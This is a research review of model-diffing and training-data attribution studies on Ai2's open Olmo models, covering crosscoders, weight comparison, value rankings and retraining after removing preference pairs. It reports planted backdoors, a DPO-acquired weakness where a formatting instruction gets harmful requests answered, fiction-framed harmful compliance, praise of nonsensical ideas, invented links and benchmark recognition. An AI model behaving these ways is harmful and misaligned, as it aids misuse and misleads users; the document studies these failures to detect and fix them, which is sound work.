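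Researchers can also create their own training record by post-training an open-weight model. *Value Drifts* (2025) does this with Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It uses checkpoints saved during SFT and preference training to measure when and how far a model's stance on a topic such as immigration moves. The post-training data is known, although the pretraining data is still private.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

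A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction in the activations and ideally corresponds to a concept people can recognize. A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for two models together.

Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes the activations from one layer of each. It turns them into a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, then uses that list to reconstruct both sets of activations:

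base activations ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(base) + constant

chat activations ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat) + constant

The strengths are the same in both equations, but each feature has two directions, one per model. If a feature's direction has zero length in the base model, it contributes nothing to the reconstruction of that model and appears to be new in the chat model. The usual score compares the two lengths:

Δⱼ = ½ × [1 + (chat length − base length) / (the larger of the two)]

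The value is 0.5 when the chat and base lengths are equal, 0.75 when the chat length is 2 and the base length is 1, and 1 when the base length is 0. Researchers typically count features above 0.9 as chat-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those below 0.1 as base-only.

### Features that only looked new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this score can be badly misleading. The original crosscoder keeps few features active by adding an L1 penalty to its training loss. The penalty for each feature is its strength multiplied by the sum of its two lengths. This penalty can make a feature look chat-only in two ways.

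**Complete shrinkage.** The penalty can push a short direction all the way to zero. Suppose a feature with strength 1 should have a length of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the penalty has a weight of 0.2. For a base length d, the loss is the squared error plus the penalty:

(0.1 − d)² + 0.2d

This is lowest at d = 0. The same calculation for the chat model gives a length of 0.9, so Δ is 1 and the feature counts as chat-only, even though the base model uses it too.

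In latent decoupling, a concept that exists in both models appears as two separate features, one chat-only and one base-only. This can happen because the crosscoder's loss doesn't penalize the split more than a single shared feature. A shared feature with a length of 1 in each model has a penalty of 2, and so do two single-model features with a length of 1 each. The team found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

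To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only feature and calculated the multiple of its chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations, then divided this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its leftover error shows which problem occurred, because shrinkage leaves the missing concept in the error, while decoupling puts it in the reconstruction under other features.

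They tested this on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The original crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the check. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text and doesn't penalize length. Because the number of features kept is limited, splitting a shared concept now uses two places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features this crosscoder found passed the check.

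A second experiment tested whether the features affect behavior. The team added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. Near the start of responses, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, features with a high Δ did no better than those with a low Δ.

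Many of the surviving features are easy to interpret. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others respond to false statements by the user or to different kinds of harmful request.

The list is still incomplete. Using every feature closed 78% of the gap near the start of responses but only 59% over whole responses. Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an existing one that now activates on different text. Because Google hasn't published Gemma 2's post-training data, nobody can check whether it included, say, many corrections of false statements. Training a crosscoder on each consecutive pair of Olmo 3 checkpoints would allow that check.

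### Comparing the weights

Crosscoders can find only features that are active in the text they are trained on. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, instead subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's and apply singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into separate directions and ranks them by size. They expect the largest directions to correspond to the main things that fine-tuning taught. They keep the top 20 directions from each of two weight matrices per layer.

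The method finds these directions without any text but requires text to interpret them. The researchers ran a million chatbot conversations through each model and found the ten that aligned most and least with each direction. A language model then summarized what those conversations had in common. The method will miss any behavior that none of the conversations trigger.

This method worked well on planted backdoors, where a secret trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of the completions with a trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

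Ordinary chat tuning was a harder test. Zhong and Raghunathan compared Ai2's first OLMo 7B with Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and OLMo was the only one whose data they could check. They had a language model label 3,000 examples from OLMo's SFT data and 3,000 from its DPO data.

| Topic | Share of OLMo's SFT and DPO data | Directions about it, out of roughly 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.84% and 7.74% | 15 |
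| Politics | 1.74% to 3.74% | 0 |
| Poetry | 0.97% and 1.27% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.13% and 0.07% | 1 |
| Prompts for the image generator Midjourney | 0.10% and 0.13% | 3 |
| Chinese ideological content | 0.10% and 0.13% | 0 |

The researchers take the low counts for emoji, poetry and Chinese ideology, and the presence of Midjourney prompts, as confirmation. But the Midjourney figures correspond to only three or four examples in each sample, and poetry had the same number of directions as Midjourney prompts despite being about ten times as common in the data.

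They don't count the results for politics and mathematics as failures, suggesting that data can be present without changing behavior much. They note that OLMo scored only 8.5% on GSM8K despite all the mathematics in its post-training data. Kou and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They reran DPO on OLMo 2 1B with extra pairs in which the preferred reply was in the user's dialect. Adding 20,000 pairs (14% of the data) had no detectable effect on dialect features that the pairs didn't contain, but adding 60,000 (33%) did.

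The explanation is plausible, but it weakens the test. If a match with the data supports the method but a mismatch is taken to show only that the data had no effect, no result can count against the method. Zhong and Raghunathan sensibly recommend checking behavior instead. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen also had the most emoji directions, with 26, but Llama had two and OLMo only one, even though OLMo used emoji about four times as often as Llama. These comparisons are also between chat models, and to show that fine-tuning introduced a habit, a tester needs to compare each model with its own base.

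### Scoring reported differences without an answer key

Other diffing methods use only the models' responses. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Elias Kempf, Simon Schrodi and colleagues compared two. In the first, a language model lists the differences between the two models' responses to the same prompt. Software groups similar differences across 1,000 prompts, and the language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis such as "Model A gives shorter answers". In the second, a separate "reader" model processes both sets of responses, and a sparse autoencoder identifies the features that are active more often for one set than the other. A language model then describes these features.

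The team scored the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each one, a language model judged which response showed the behavior more, or that neither did, without knowing what the hypothesis predicted. This gives two measures of generalization:

frequency = (right + wrong) / all prompts

accuracy = right / (right + wrong)

If the behavior appears in 50 of the 500 comparisons and the hypothesis correctly identifies the model in 45 of those 50, the frequency is 10% and the accuracy is 90%. Guessing would be 50% accurate. Earlier work combined the two measures into one score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). That score is 0.1 both for a rare behavior that always identifies the right model (10% frequency, 100% accuracy) and for one that always appears but barely distinguishes the two models (100% frequency, 55% accuracy).

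Three language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness, meaning how valuable it would be if true, and for abstraction. On the abstraction scale, "uses more pipe characters" is at the low end and a general way of reasoning is at the high end.

The team tested three pairs of models. The first was a Qwen chat model before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, and the second was a Gemma chat model before and after fine-tuning to assume that the user is female. The third was the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview. These are some of the hypotheses:

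| Pair | Reported difference | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Gives unethical or dangerous advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Qwen | Gives much shorter responses | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Gemma | Makes up specific, confident details | Language model | 72.0% | 26.5% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemini | Uses tables to organize information | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
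| Gemini | Uses more pipes and hyphens in tables | Sparse autoencoder | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.0 | 1.33 |

The methods performed about equally well on generalization and interestingness. Average accuracy was above 87% for both fine-tuned pairs, but on Gemini it was 63.4% for the language-model method and 72.3% for the sparse autoencoder. Ordinary revisions may therefore be harder to describe than deliberate fine-tuning. The methods differed most clearly in abstraction, where the language-model method averaged 3.8 to 4.3 and the sparse autoencoder 2.4 to 3.5.

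Some reports could be checked directly. The fine-tuned Qwen model's responses averaged 68 tokens, down from 496 before fine-tuning. The share of Gemini responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, close to the 11.4% frequency in the table.

Neither method found the assumption that Gemma's user is female. The fine-tuned model made this assumption when asked, for example, what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to reveal it, and even on those, the fine-tuned model didn't make it significantly more often than the original. The scoring system evaluates only the differences that a method reports, so it can't penalize this omission, and Kempf and colleagues knew about the omission only because someone had planted the assumption.

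None of the three pairs consists of a base and a chat model, and none has a public post-training record. With consecutive checkpoints from an open model, testers could also check for some omissions by measuring known changes independently and seeing whether a method reports them.

Comparing consecutive checkpoints can also reveal changes that don't appear in responses. After SFT, OLMo 2 7B almost never used features of African American English by default, so its responses could hardly show a further decline. Kou and colleagues instead gave the model two prewritten replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English, and measured how DPO changed the probability of each. After they adjusted for length and for how likely each reply had been before DPO, DPO favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in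 all ten series. They had not planned this adjusted analysis in advance, and the analysis they had planned found a clear effect in only two series.

### Values across the stages of Olmo 3

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* uses the Olmo 3 record to study a much broader kind of change. The test has 43,960 queries, each pitting two of 265 values against each other without naming them. The values include "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity". A language model scores each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favors each of the two values, and the value with the higher score wins.

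The researchers convert these wins into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that resembles chess ratings. It gives each value a score s so that the probability of value A beating value B is:

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

When two scores differ by 1, the item with the higher score has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Such rankings describe some models better than others. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that rankings predicted 88.1% of new comparisons correctly for Grok 4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini. Chance accuracy is 50%.

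The team tested Olmo 3 7B at five points: the base model, SFT on reasoning examples, SFT on ordinary instructions, DPO and RL. The ranking changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, and least during RL, probably because Olmo's RL tasks reward answers that a program can verify rather than answers that people prefer.

Instruction SFT, whose data includes examples of safe behavior, moved safety-related values such as "trauma responsiveness" up the ranking. DPO moved them back down, while values such as "luxury" and "goal orientation" rose. Ai2 reports that Goodfire found a matching result on standard refusal tests, where preference training made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, including requests for dangerous instructions disguised as fiction. Goodfire also saw this in Llama models trained on the same preference data, so the effect probably isn't specific to one training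 run.

But the results for the 265 values aren't independent. For some values, such as "intellectual property rights", the highest-scoring responses are mostly refusals, so a model that simply refuses less will drop on many values at once. To reduce this problem, the researchers wrote a second set of queries that don't call for refusal. Value changes were still related to refusal on this set, though less strongly, perhaps because a model's safety-related values tend to change together.

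They also tried to predict the changes from the training data alone. For each DPO pair, they subtracted the SFT model's activations on the rejected response from its activations on the preferred one, then measured how closely the average difference aligned with a direction for each value. Sun, Conmy and Engels report a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a workshop version of the study, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They add that most of the change was a decline in refusals, and that the method was probably detecting only that decline.

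The best-supported entry in an answer key for the DPO stage is that Olmo 3 refuses less afterward. A diffing method that detects this change has found most of what the value rankings show, and an answer key with a separate entry for each value would count the same change many times.

Predictions for other datasets were less reliable, and the team calls its overall results somewhat inconclusive. Training on one dataset meant to teach harmlessness made Olmo less safe. Its preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones but much less safe than what the model would have written itself. In another experiment, training on 16,000 of Olmo's DPO pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped changed its values more than training on the same pairs in their original order. The SFT model was apparently easier to push toward safety than away from it. A tester therefore can't establish the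 ground truth from the data alone, even for a single documented stage. *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) examines individual preference pairs for OLMo 2.

### The chat format and the base model

A base model may respond to a question with more questions or by writing both sides of a conversation. Comparing it with a chat model will therefore show a large difference, but much of that difference comes from the chat model having learned to take turns, which is a real but very uninformative effect of training.

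The crosscoder results show that the chat format accounts for much of the difference between the base and chat models. In this format, special markers separate the user's messages from the model's. In Gemma 2 2B, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on these markers. Minder and colleagues also ran the base model's activations through the later layers of the chat model, replacing them with the chat model's activations only at the markers. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the features did. The gap between the two models was also more than three times as large near the start of a response as over the whole response.

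The choice of prompt can also change the size of a measured difference. In the main comparison by Kou and colleagues, the base OLMo 2 7B scores 0.023 for matching informal English, but it scores 0.413 when prompted in the chat format. The DPO model scores 0.009, so the measured drop after post-training is either 0.014 or 0.404, depending on which base score a tester uses.

Comparing the SFT and DPO models avoids most of this problem, since both have learned the same format. With the format fixed, Kou and colleagues found that preference training reduced the matching of informal English in all ten series. To study the effects of SFT, a tester could run the base model with and without the chat format and count only the differences from the SFT model that appear both times. The tester could also fine-tune the base model on a small set of bland conversations and use the result as the baseline,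 though even this may bring out more than the format. For example, Rosser and Lee's Olmo models leaned liberal on political questions after training only on coding problems.

Mid-training causes the opposite error, because it already trained the Olmo 3 base model on some assistant-style text. If the SFT data is full of step-by-step solutions, a tester might list "solves problems step by step" as a change caused by SFT. A crosscoder that correctly marks this feature as shared would then lose points. Before adding an entry like this, the tester should measure the behavior at checkpoints before and after mid-training.

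## Removing suspect examples and retraining

Comparing checkpoints can trace a behavior to one training stage, but that stage may have used hundreds of thousands of examples. To narrow the cause, researchers have to remove or alter the examples ranked most likely to be responsible, retrain, and compare the result with that of removing random examples. Two studies did this with Ai2's open models, one on OLMo 2 and one on Olmo 3, and got very different results.

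### A harmful habit that OLMo 2 picked up in DPO

Xiao and Aranguri studied a weakness that OLMo 2 7B acquired during DPO. The SFT checkpoint, from before DPO, and the DPO checkpoint both refuse certain harmful requests. If the request ends with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, the SFT checkpoint still refuses, but the DPO checkpoint often complies. For one request to write something dishonest, the DPO checkpoint complied in 95% of responses with the word limit and in none without it.

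The researchers noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of real chatbot conversations, and took 120 test prompts from it. They generated 100 responses to each prompt and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, rate the harmfulness of each response. A human who labeled 500 of the responses agreed with GPT-5-mini on 90.6% of them. After retraining on the unaltered DPO data, 7.63% of responses were harmful. For OLMo 2 32B, the figure was 25%.

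This makes a good test of attribution because nobody planted the behavior and Ai2 has published both checkpoints and all 378,341 preference pairs used to train the first into the second.

### Matching the behavior to preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri represent both the behavior and each training pair as a direction in the model's activations. They run the responses through the SFT checkpoint and average the activations at one layer over all the tokens in a response. If ā is that average, the two vectors are:

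v(behavior) = ā(DPO model's response) − ā(SFT model's response)

v(pair) = ā(preferred response) − ā(rejected response)

The behavior vector describes how the model's response to a prompt changed, and the pair vector describes the change that one training example rewards. The score for each pair is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which depends only on their directions:

score = v(behavior) · v(pair) / (|v(behavior)| × |v(pair)|)

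Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the behavior vector is (3, 1), a pair vector of (6, 2) scores 1 because it points the same way. A pair vector of (−3, −1) scores −1 because it points the opposite way, and (1, −3) scores 0 because it is at a right angle to the behavior vector.

To build a behavior vector for this weakness, the researchers had another language model write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 that produced harmful responses only when the DPO checkpoint was given a formatting instruction, then averaged their vectors. To check the averaged vector, they added it to the SFT checkpoint's activations. Harmful responses rose from 0% to 29% when the prompt had a formatting instruction and barely changed when it didn't, so the vector seems to capture this weakness rather than harmfulness in general.

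In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response complies with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refuses. Many of these requests also include detailed instructions about tone or format. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred response is the refusal.

### What happened after retraining

Xiao and Aranguri compared this ranking with two others. One adapts LESS, an existing method that finds training examples whose gradients (the weight changes they would cause) align with the weight changes that would produce the harmful responses. The other uses GPT-5-mini to rate the toxicity of both responses in every pair, then ranks pairs by how much more toxic the preferred response is than the rejected one.

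The researchers then either removed the top-ranked pairs or swapped their labels, so that the model trained to prefer the response it had previously trained to avoid. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after retraining:

| Ranking method | Removed 3,000 | Removed 12,000 | Removed 30,000 | Swapped 3,000 | Swapped 12,000 | Swapped 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
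| Activation vectors | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Language-model ratings | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing 30,000 pairs selected with activation vectors reduced harmful responses by 63% from the 7.63% baseline, and swapping them reduced harmful responses by 78%. Part of the reduction from swapping has little to do with finding the right pairs, since swapping 30,000 random pairs also produced a 35% reduction. This is probably because wrong labels weaken everything that DPO teaches. Compared with random changes of the same size, the reductions are 57% for removal and 67% for swapping. When only 12,000 pairs were swapped, random selection reduced harmful responses more than activation vectors did.

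The random rows also give a rough idea of how much the results vary between training runs. Removing different numbers of random pairs gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, a wider spread than the reported error bars of about half a point would suggest. All three methods clearly identified pairs that affect the rate, but when 30,000 pairs were removed, the two best methods gave 2.86% and 3.61%, which is too small a difference to show which is better.

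The gradient method did worse after removing 30,000 pairs than after removing 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients become unreliable for examples unlike the target behavior, whereas activation vectors still track its meaning. They didn't test this explanation, and noise between runs could account for some of the difference.

Removing pairs had no clear effect on mathematics or instruction following, but swapping 30,000 of them lowered GSM8K accuracy from 72.5% to about 68%. Both methods made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

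**Costs.** Xiao and Aranguri report that ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with activation vectors, $320 with gradients and $500 with language-model ratings. But the $30 excludes the cost of building the behavior vector, for which GPT-5-mini had to rate 3.2 million responses. These came from testing 8,000 requests on two checkpoints, with and without a formatting instruction, 100 times in each combination. The $500 method needed only about a quarter as many ratings. The low price of activation vectors would therefore matter most to someone who already has a behavior vector or can build one from fewer responses.

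**Dropping whole sources.** Ai2 built the preference data from the responses of 20 language models. GPT-4o graded the responses to each prompt. The best became the preferred response, and a random one of the others became the rejected response. Xiao and Aranguri identified the four models that were most overrepresented among the preferred responses in the top 3,000 pairs, then dropped every pair containing a response from any of them. With the best of their ranking methods, this reduced the behavior by about 84%, to 1.17%, without lowering GSM8K accuracy.

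Removing four models' responses is much less selective than removing 30,000 pairs. The four models wrote about 93,000 of the preferred responses, so the researchers dropped at least a quarter of the dataset. Each ranking method picked a different set of four, and removing any of the sets they tested reduced the behavior by more than half. Several groups of models may have been partly responsible, or dropping almost any four might help. Retraining without four randomly chosen models would help distinguish between these explanations.

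For the same reason, the OLMo 2 test doesn't provide a list of the pairs that caused the behavior. Removing pairs according to different rankings greatly reduced the behavior, and the top 30,000 pairs in any of these rankings probably include many that contributed nothing. Anyone who uses this behavior to test a new attribution method should score the method by how much the behavior falls after removal and retraining, compared with removing random pairs, rather than by how closely its ranking matches an earlier one.

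### Looking for behaviors without naming them

Xiao and Aranguri also looked for changes they hadn't specified in advance. They calculated vectors for random chatbot prompts and random training pairs, then grouped those with similar patterns of scores. One group involved bold text, another involved longer replies to greetings, and two involved harmful requests.

Direct measurements confirmed the changes in style. The average reply to a short greeting grew from about 20 tokens before DPO to 34 after it, and the average number of bold markers per response rose from 1.1 to 6.1. The same approach revealed a weakness to harmful role-play requests in Olmo 3 7B. On the prompts in that group, harmful responses rose from 39.3% to 70.0% during DPO. These changes are well measured and testers could use them, but nobody has confirmed their causes by removing the matching pairs and retraining. The researchers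 don't claim that this approach alone would have found the weakness to formatting instructions.

### Predicting what a preference dataset will teach

*Anatomy of Post-Training* describes an attempt to search Dolci, the data behind Olmo 3, for unwanted lessons before training. Goodfire calls this approach predictive data debugging. The company published both this study and Xiao and Aranguri's, and it is building these techniques into Silico, a commercial platform for model developers, so it has a financial interest in the results.

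The team mostly worked with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that it had fine-tuned on Dolci's SFT data. It ran the dataset's preference pairs through this model and used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, which it sorted into 814 groups that tend to be active together. For each pair and each group, it then calculated:

u = (features active only in the preferred response − features active only in the rejected response) / all features in the group

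If a group has four features, two of them active only in the preferred response and one only in the rejected response, u is (2 − 1)/4, or 0.25. A feature counts as active if it fires on more than 1% of the response's tokens.

The team also sorted the preference pairs into 512 clusters by subject and compared the average u inside and outside each cluster. It formed the clusters using features from both responses, ignoring which one was preferred, so that the clustering itself would not create a difference between preferred and rejected responses. A typical finding would be that refusals are rejected more often in pairs about illicit fiction than in the rest of the dataset. The team would then predict that DPO will make the model refuse such requests less often.

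To test the predictions, the team sampled responses to Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measured how much each group of features had changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Many of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data.

Goodfire presents the 0.9 as a match with "what the model actually learns", but the measurement compares only features, and only on prompts from the training dataset. DPO trains a model to make its responses more like the preferred ones, so features common in those responses should become more common on the same prompts. The figure doesn't mean that the method finds 90% of new behaviors, and it could still miss a rare and serious one despite a high overall match.

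What the method found in Dolci may be better evidence of its usefulness. Some of the behaviors in the table are ones that few people would think to test for:

| Change after DPO on Dolci | Result of the team's fixes |
|---|---|
| Complies with more harmful requests, often ones framed as fiction | One method worked fairly consistently on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters |
| Uses more bold text, emoji, tables and other formatting | Two methods mostly reversed it, but targeting one kind of formatting reduced others too |
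| Gives more links on sensitive topics, nearly all of them invented | Statistically significant but partial reduction |
| Praises users for nonsensical ideas about physics | Not statistically significant |
| Writes a strange genre of fan fiction about flatulence and dying fish | Not statistically significant |
| Recognizes which benchmark a question comes from | Not statistically significant |

The fix that worked best for harmful requests was reward shaping, which changes how much the model learns from a pair without removing it. In simplified form, the loss for each pair is:

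loss = −log σ(βΔ + λs)

Each pair of responses pushes on the model with a strength proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ + λs), where σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x). Δ measures how far training has already moved the model toward the preferred response, s is how much more the preferred response shows the unwanted trait than the rejected one does, and β and λ are fixed weights. At the start of training, Δ is 0, so this factor is 0.5 for a pair with no difference in the trait. If λs is 2, the factor is 0.12, and the model learns about a quarter as much from that pair. Reversing the sign of λ strengthens the trait instead.

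Removing examples can only prevent the model from learning what those examples teach, whereas reward shaping can train it to refuse more harmful requests than it did before DPO. Reward shaping is therefore useful for repairing a model but less informative about causes, because raising refusals above their earlier level doesn't show which examples had lowered them.

The failed fixes are hard to interpret. The team removed examples matching the fan fiction from the DPO data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. The team then found a much larger set of similar stories in the SFT data. They suggest that DPO strengthened a habit the model already had, perhaps through related examples, but they didn't test this by retraining the SFT stage without those stories.

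### Why the team still planted traits

A fix for a natural behavior can fail for more than one reason, so the team also tested its methods on five planted traits, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and a tendency to bring up goblins. To plant them, the team rewrote the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts and made new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts. The model trained to bring up goblins did so in about half of its responses, even on unrelated subjects.

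One of the fixes was inoculation prompting, in which researchers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, so the model can learn the trait as a response to that instruction rather than as a general habit. They omit the instruction when they use the model. This substantially reduced the planted traits, but when the team tried it on Dolci's effect on responses to harmful requests, it helped inconsistently and often not at all. Steering the model's activations during training also reduced the planted traits, but the team had to change the design before it helped with harmful requests.

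The planted traits confirmed that the methods can work but were a poor guide to which ones would work on a behavior nobody had planted. This was true even though the team had planted the traits fairly realistically, by spreading the altered examples through a full post-training dataset. Ai2 (2026) credits the open release for making the tests on unplanted behavior possible, since Goodfire could change one part of the training process and compare the result with the official Olmo checkpoints.

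### Broad habits that survived filtering

Rosser and Lee were surprised to find that removing suspect SFT examples mostly didn't remove the behaviors that SFT introduces. They used the mid-trained Olmo 3 7B model and a 1% sample of its SFT data for reasoning models, about 25,000 examples. To save money, they trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains much smaller matrices added to them.

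They picked seven behaviors that were more common after SFT and wrote 100 test questions for each. They then ranked the training examples in four ways. A language model read and rated each example, a simple classifier scored its activations, and a third method adapted Xiao and Aranguri's vectors to SFT data, which has no rejected responses. The fourth method, EK-FAC, uses gradients to estimate each example's influence on the model.

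For each ranking, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% or 25% of the examples and retrained. The table shows which behaviors filtering reduced more than random removal did, and which appeared after training on coding problems alone:

| Behavior | Filtering beat random removal | Appeared after coding problems alone |
|---|---|---|
| Using bold and other formatting | No | Yes, but weaker |
| Presenting both sides of an argument | No | Yes |
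| Citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism | No, apart from one failed run | Yes |
| Leaning liberal on political questions | No | Yes |
| Favoring the Chinese government's positions | No | Yes |
| Telling users that their feelings are valid | No | Yes, but weaker |
| Refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user | Yes | No |

In the failed run, filtering only appeared to work. Removing the examples that the classifier had linked to ethical frameworks greatly reduced that behavior, but the resulting model behaved like the mid-trained one on every other test too, because it had not learned to act as an assistant. Models that scored lower on the seven behaviors often scored lower as assistants in general, so a tester should measure both.

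The model's use of the phrase "your feelings are valid" is particularly puzzling. Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings". Removing the 2,500 examples that seemed most responsible didn't make the model use the phrase any less.

Rosser and Lee also deleted every bold marker from the training examples, but the retrained model used bold in just as many of its answers as before.

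The results for refusal were different. Filtering reduced it, and training on coding problems alone didn't produce it. The model began to refuse when the researchers supplemented the coding data with the quarter of the examples most associated with refusal. This is good evidence that those examples can restore the behavior, though a comparison with a random quarter would have shown how much the ranking mattered.

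### A planted test of the same methods

A possible explanation for the failures is that the rankings were bad. To check, Rosser and Lee built a positive control from 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, while training on the ordinary half alone did not. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove:

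| Method | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned responses after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation vectors | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Classifier | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model ratings | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| Correct labels | 100% | 0.00% |

So at least three of the methods can find the cause of a behavior when that cause is concentrated in one kind of example. Finding the cause of a naturally occurring behavior is much harder. In the control, half of the dataset was bad, all in the same way, whereas the examples behind a habit like presenting both sides might be few, varied or barely recognizable. The control rules out a basic failure of the methods, but it doesn't show that they would find such examples if they existed.

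The language-model ratings may also have suited some behaviors better than others. The prompt told the model to ignore each example's topic and look for patterns such as compliance, deference and hedging. These patterns are relevant to presenting both sides but have little to do with using bold text.

The control also shows that a method that finds more examples with the right label doesn't necessarily reduce the behavior more. EK-FAC removed more of the risky advice than activation vectors did, but left twice as much misalignment. Some risky examples may contribute far more to misalignment than others, although the difference between the two training runs could also be partly noise.

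### Why the results differ

Xiao and Aranguri's success and Rosser and Lee's failures come from experiments that differ in nearly every respect:

| | Xiao and Aranguri | Rosser and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | DPO | SFT |
| Data | All 378,341 pairs | 1% sample, about 25,000 examples |
| Starting model | OLMo 2 7B after SFT | Olmo 3 7B after mid-training |
| Behavior | Harmful compliance with one kind of prompt | Seven, mostly broad habits |
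| Share of the data removed | 0.8% to 8% | 10% or 25% |

Rosser and Lee removed more data, so the amount removed can't explain the difference. The type of behavior may explain a good deal of it. Xiao and Aranguri reduced a failure to refuse, and refusal is also the only behavior that Rosser and Lee could filter, so the two studies agree on the behavior they share. Training examples in which a model refuses a harmful request are easy to recognize, and coding problems contain few examples that could replace them. *Chunky Post-Training* also traced several unintended behaviors of Tülu 3 to simple patterns in its post-training data, such as an unnoticed correlation, so attribution to ordinary post-training data is possible outside DPO on Olmo models.

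Rosser and Lee's explanation is that SFT elicited most of their seven behaviors rather than teaching them. On this view, mid-training had already given the model one or more assistant characters, with habits such as presenting both sides, and almost any SFT data would bring them out. The coding experiment shows that other data can produce most of the behaviors, but not that an assistant character is the reason. Rosser and Lee say that a weak effect spread across all the data is also possible.

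They have some further evidence for the first explanation. When they made the mid-trained model start its reasoning with "Okay", it behaved more like the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviors the difference disappeared. A clear difference remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings, the same behaviors that were weak or absent after training on coding problems. In another test, they cut off responses by Ai2's published Olmo 3 reasoning model just before a behavior appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. The mid-trained model usually showed the behavior too, except for refusal and validating feelings.

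Validating feelings therefore doesn't fit the simple rule that filtering can remove taught behaviors but not elicited ones. Filtering didn't remove it, although Rosser and Lee think SFT taught it. Filtering worked somewhat better on this behavior when they started from a checkpoint before mid-training, as they would expect from their explanation. They tried only two behaviors this way, and still found the effect surprisingly small.

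The training stage probably matters as well. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, leaving formatting tokens out of DPO brought bold text most of the way back to its level before DPO, whereas deleting bold markers from Rosser and Lee's SFT data had no effect. These results would make sense if DPO had added a preference for formatting to a habit the model already had. But the two experiments also used different models and methods, and no study has tested the same behavior in both stages while holding everything else constant.

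Nobody has tested how much the reduced training affected Rosser and Lee's results. Their fine-tuned model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's published model and 14.5% for the mid-trained one. A short LoRA run might mostly bring out existing behaviors, while training on all the data might teach new ones that depend on particular examples. Each behavior score also came from only 100 responses, so a small advantage over random removal could have gone unnoticed.

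The increase in bold text during OLMo 2's DPO stage would be a good test case for some of these explanations. It is a broad habit, like most of Rosser and Lee's, but it appeared in the full DPO run that Xiao and Aranguri studied. Researchers could rank the same 378,341 pairs by how much they favor bold text, remove the top 30,000 and retrain. If this reduced bold text much more than random removal did, it would show that filtering can work on a broad habit, and the training stage or the small LoRA run would more likely explain Rosser and Lee's result.

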